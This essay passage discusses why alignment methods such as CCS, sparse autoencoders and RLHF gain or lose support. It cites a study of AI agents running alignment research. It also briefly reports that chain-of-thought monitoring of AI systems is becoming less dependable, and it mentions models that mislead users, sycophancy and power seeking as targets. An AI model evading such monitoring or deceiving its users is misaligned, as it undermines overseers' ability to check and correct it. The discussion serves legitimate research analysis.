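The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using data on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, between 1975 and 2003. It compared the small research areas where they had worked with similar areas whose eminent scientists were still alive.

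After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the area, relative to the comparison group, and everyone else published about 9% more. Much of the new work came from people in other fields, and it was disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, rather than because the stars controlled money or journals.

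People who had never collaborated with the star were already writing nearly 90% of the papers in these areas, so the areas weren't closed to outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues found a change in who contributed, and they caution against applying that finding to fields with a different structure.

Prominent alignment researchers have changed direction themselves, as Neel Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind did over SAEs, but this doesn't show that newcomers feel free to challenge them. There is some reason to doubt that they do. Azoulay and colleagues found suggestive evidence that fewer outsiders enter an area after a leading researcher dies if the area is tight-knit or relies on a narrow set of techniques, and interpretability in 2024 had both features. One could check whether people with no ties to DeepMind or Anthropic wrote a larger share of SAE papers after March 2025.

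### The method that stayed

Fast experiments are not enough to make researchers abandon a method. Researchers can also run small versions of RLHF quickly, and its flaws were public by July 2023, but they have not abandoned it.

No quick test could refute the case for RLHF as the "Banana" proof refuted the case for CCS, because the main practical claim for RLHF is that people prefer the resulting model's answers, and they generally do. Showing that the model sometimes misleads its users doesn't refute that claim. RLHF is also harder to give up than CCS, which was only a research project, because a company would need something to replace it.

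We can't tell from RLHF which of these reasons matters more, because both apply to it. SAEs are slightly more informative, since they also lacked a decisive test but had few commercial users. They lost DeepMind's support almost as quickly as CCS lost its rationale, although other researchers continued working on them. This suggests that a method can lose much of its support without a decisive refutation, and that commercial use does more to sustain a method than the lack of a decisive test does. A better test would be a widely sold method that someone had easily refuted, but none of the cases here fits.

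### When the models change

In the herding models, a method's value is fixed, and researchers only have to find out whether it is good or bad. That assumption suits research on candidate genes, because the serotonin gene worked the same way in 2019 as it had in 1996. Language models change every few months, so an alignment method can stop working even if everyone judged it correctly at first, much as antibiotics lose their effect when bacteria evolve.

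Developers often look for misbehaviour by having one AI system read the reasoning that another writes out as it works. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that this method is becoming less dependable, as newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. This could happen even if nobody had exaggerated the method's value. In May, the institute had said that such oversight techniques largely worked well, but warned that they depended on properties that future systems might not have.

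If a method stops working because models have changed, its use could rise and fall just as it would after a burst of hype. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by rerunning the method on the older models. If it still works there, the models have changed, and if it fails, it was never as good as people thought. CCS failed on T5-11B, one of the models its inventors first used it on. SAEs did poorly as classifiers on the Gemma 2 models that DeepMind had trained them for. Changes in the models therefore don't explain either decline.

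### Automated researchers

AI systems may soon run much of this cycle themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small open model, ran the training in about half an hour on one processor and posted the result for the others to see.

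The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result a method closed. Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

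On all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

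The agents also crowded onto the same methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals followed the approach of one 2023 paper, and for power seeking, 95% used some form of training on preferences. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which all the agents had read. But on two problems, the agents switched to another kind of training once it scored better. They had no reputations or grants to protect, so their crowding was easier to reverse than crowding in a human field might be.

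In a separate test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours training an early, only partly aligned version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent used about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta collected over 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot. If such results hold up, a company could try dozens of alternatives to its usual training in the time it once needed to gather the data for one.

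This is good evidence that researchers will be able to improve methods faster when they already have a trustworthy score. It is weaker evidence that they will find out sooner when a score is misleading, which was the difficulty with SAEs. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, their gains didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues also left out problems that are hard to score, such as finding out what a model knows, which is the aim of CCS. They expect progress to slow where failures appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, because each test would also take days.

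### Dropping a method too soon

Quick experiments make it easy to replace a method that has failed a test, even if somebody could have repaired it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains one fault in CCS that looks repairable. If a prompt ends in "Banana", the word appears in both the "Yes" and "No" copies, so its effect should cancel out when CCS compares them. But a network may also represent combinations of features, such as whether *exactly one* of "the prompt says Banana" and "the answer is Yes" is true.

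For a "Banana" prompt, this combined feature is 0 in the "Yes" copy and 1 in the "No" copy, a difference of −1. For a "Shed" prompt, the values are reversed and the difference is +1, so CCS can sort the prompts by their last word. If researchers first separate the two groups and subtract each group's average "Yes" and "No" activity, both differences become zero, but differences between true and false answers within each group remain.

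The paper appeared in July 2024, seven months after the refutation, when much of the interest in CCS had gone. Little may have been lost by the delay, because Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods of this kind to still fail to distinguish a model's own knowledge from the beliefs of characters it simulates, and removing stray words doesn't solve that. They were more than 95% sure that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment, but only about 70% sure about the wider family of methods that look for consistency without labels, so someone who dropped the whole family because of the "Banana" result would have gone further than they did.

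The charge of overcorrection is harder to dismiss for SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen later got better steering by choosing the features differently. They could do this with little effort because the dictionaries were still online. An abandoned alignment method is easier to revive than a closed laboratory, provided someone still thinks the method is worth an afternoon's work.
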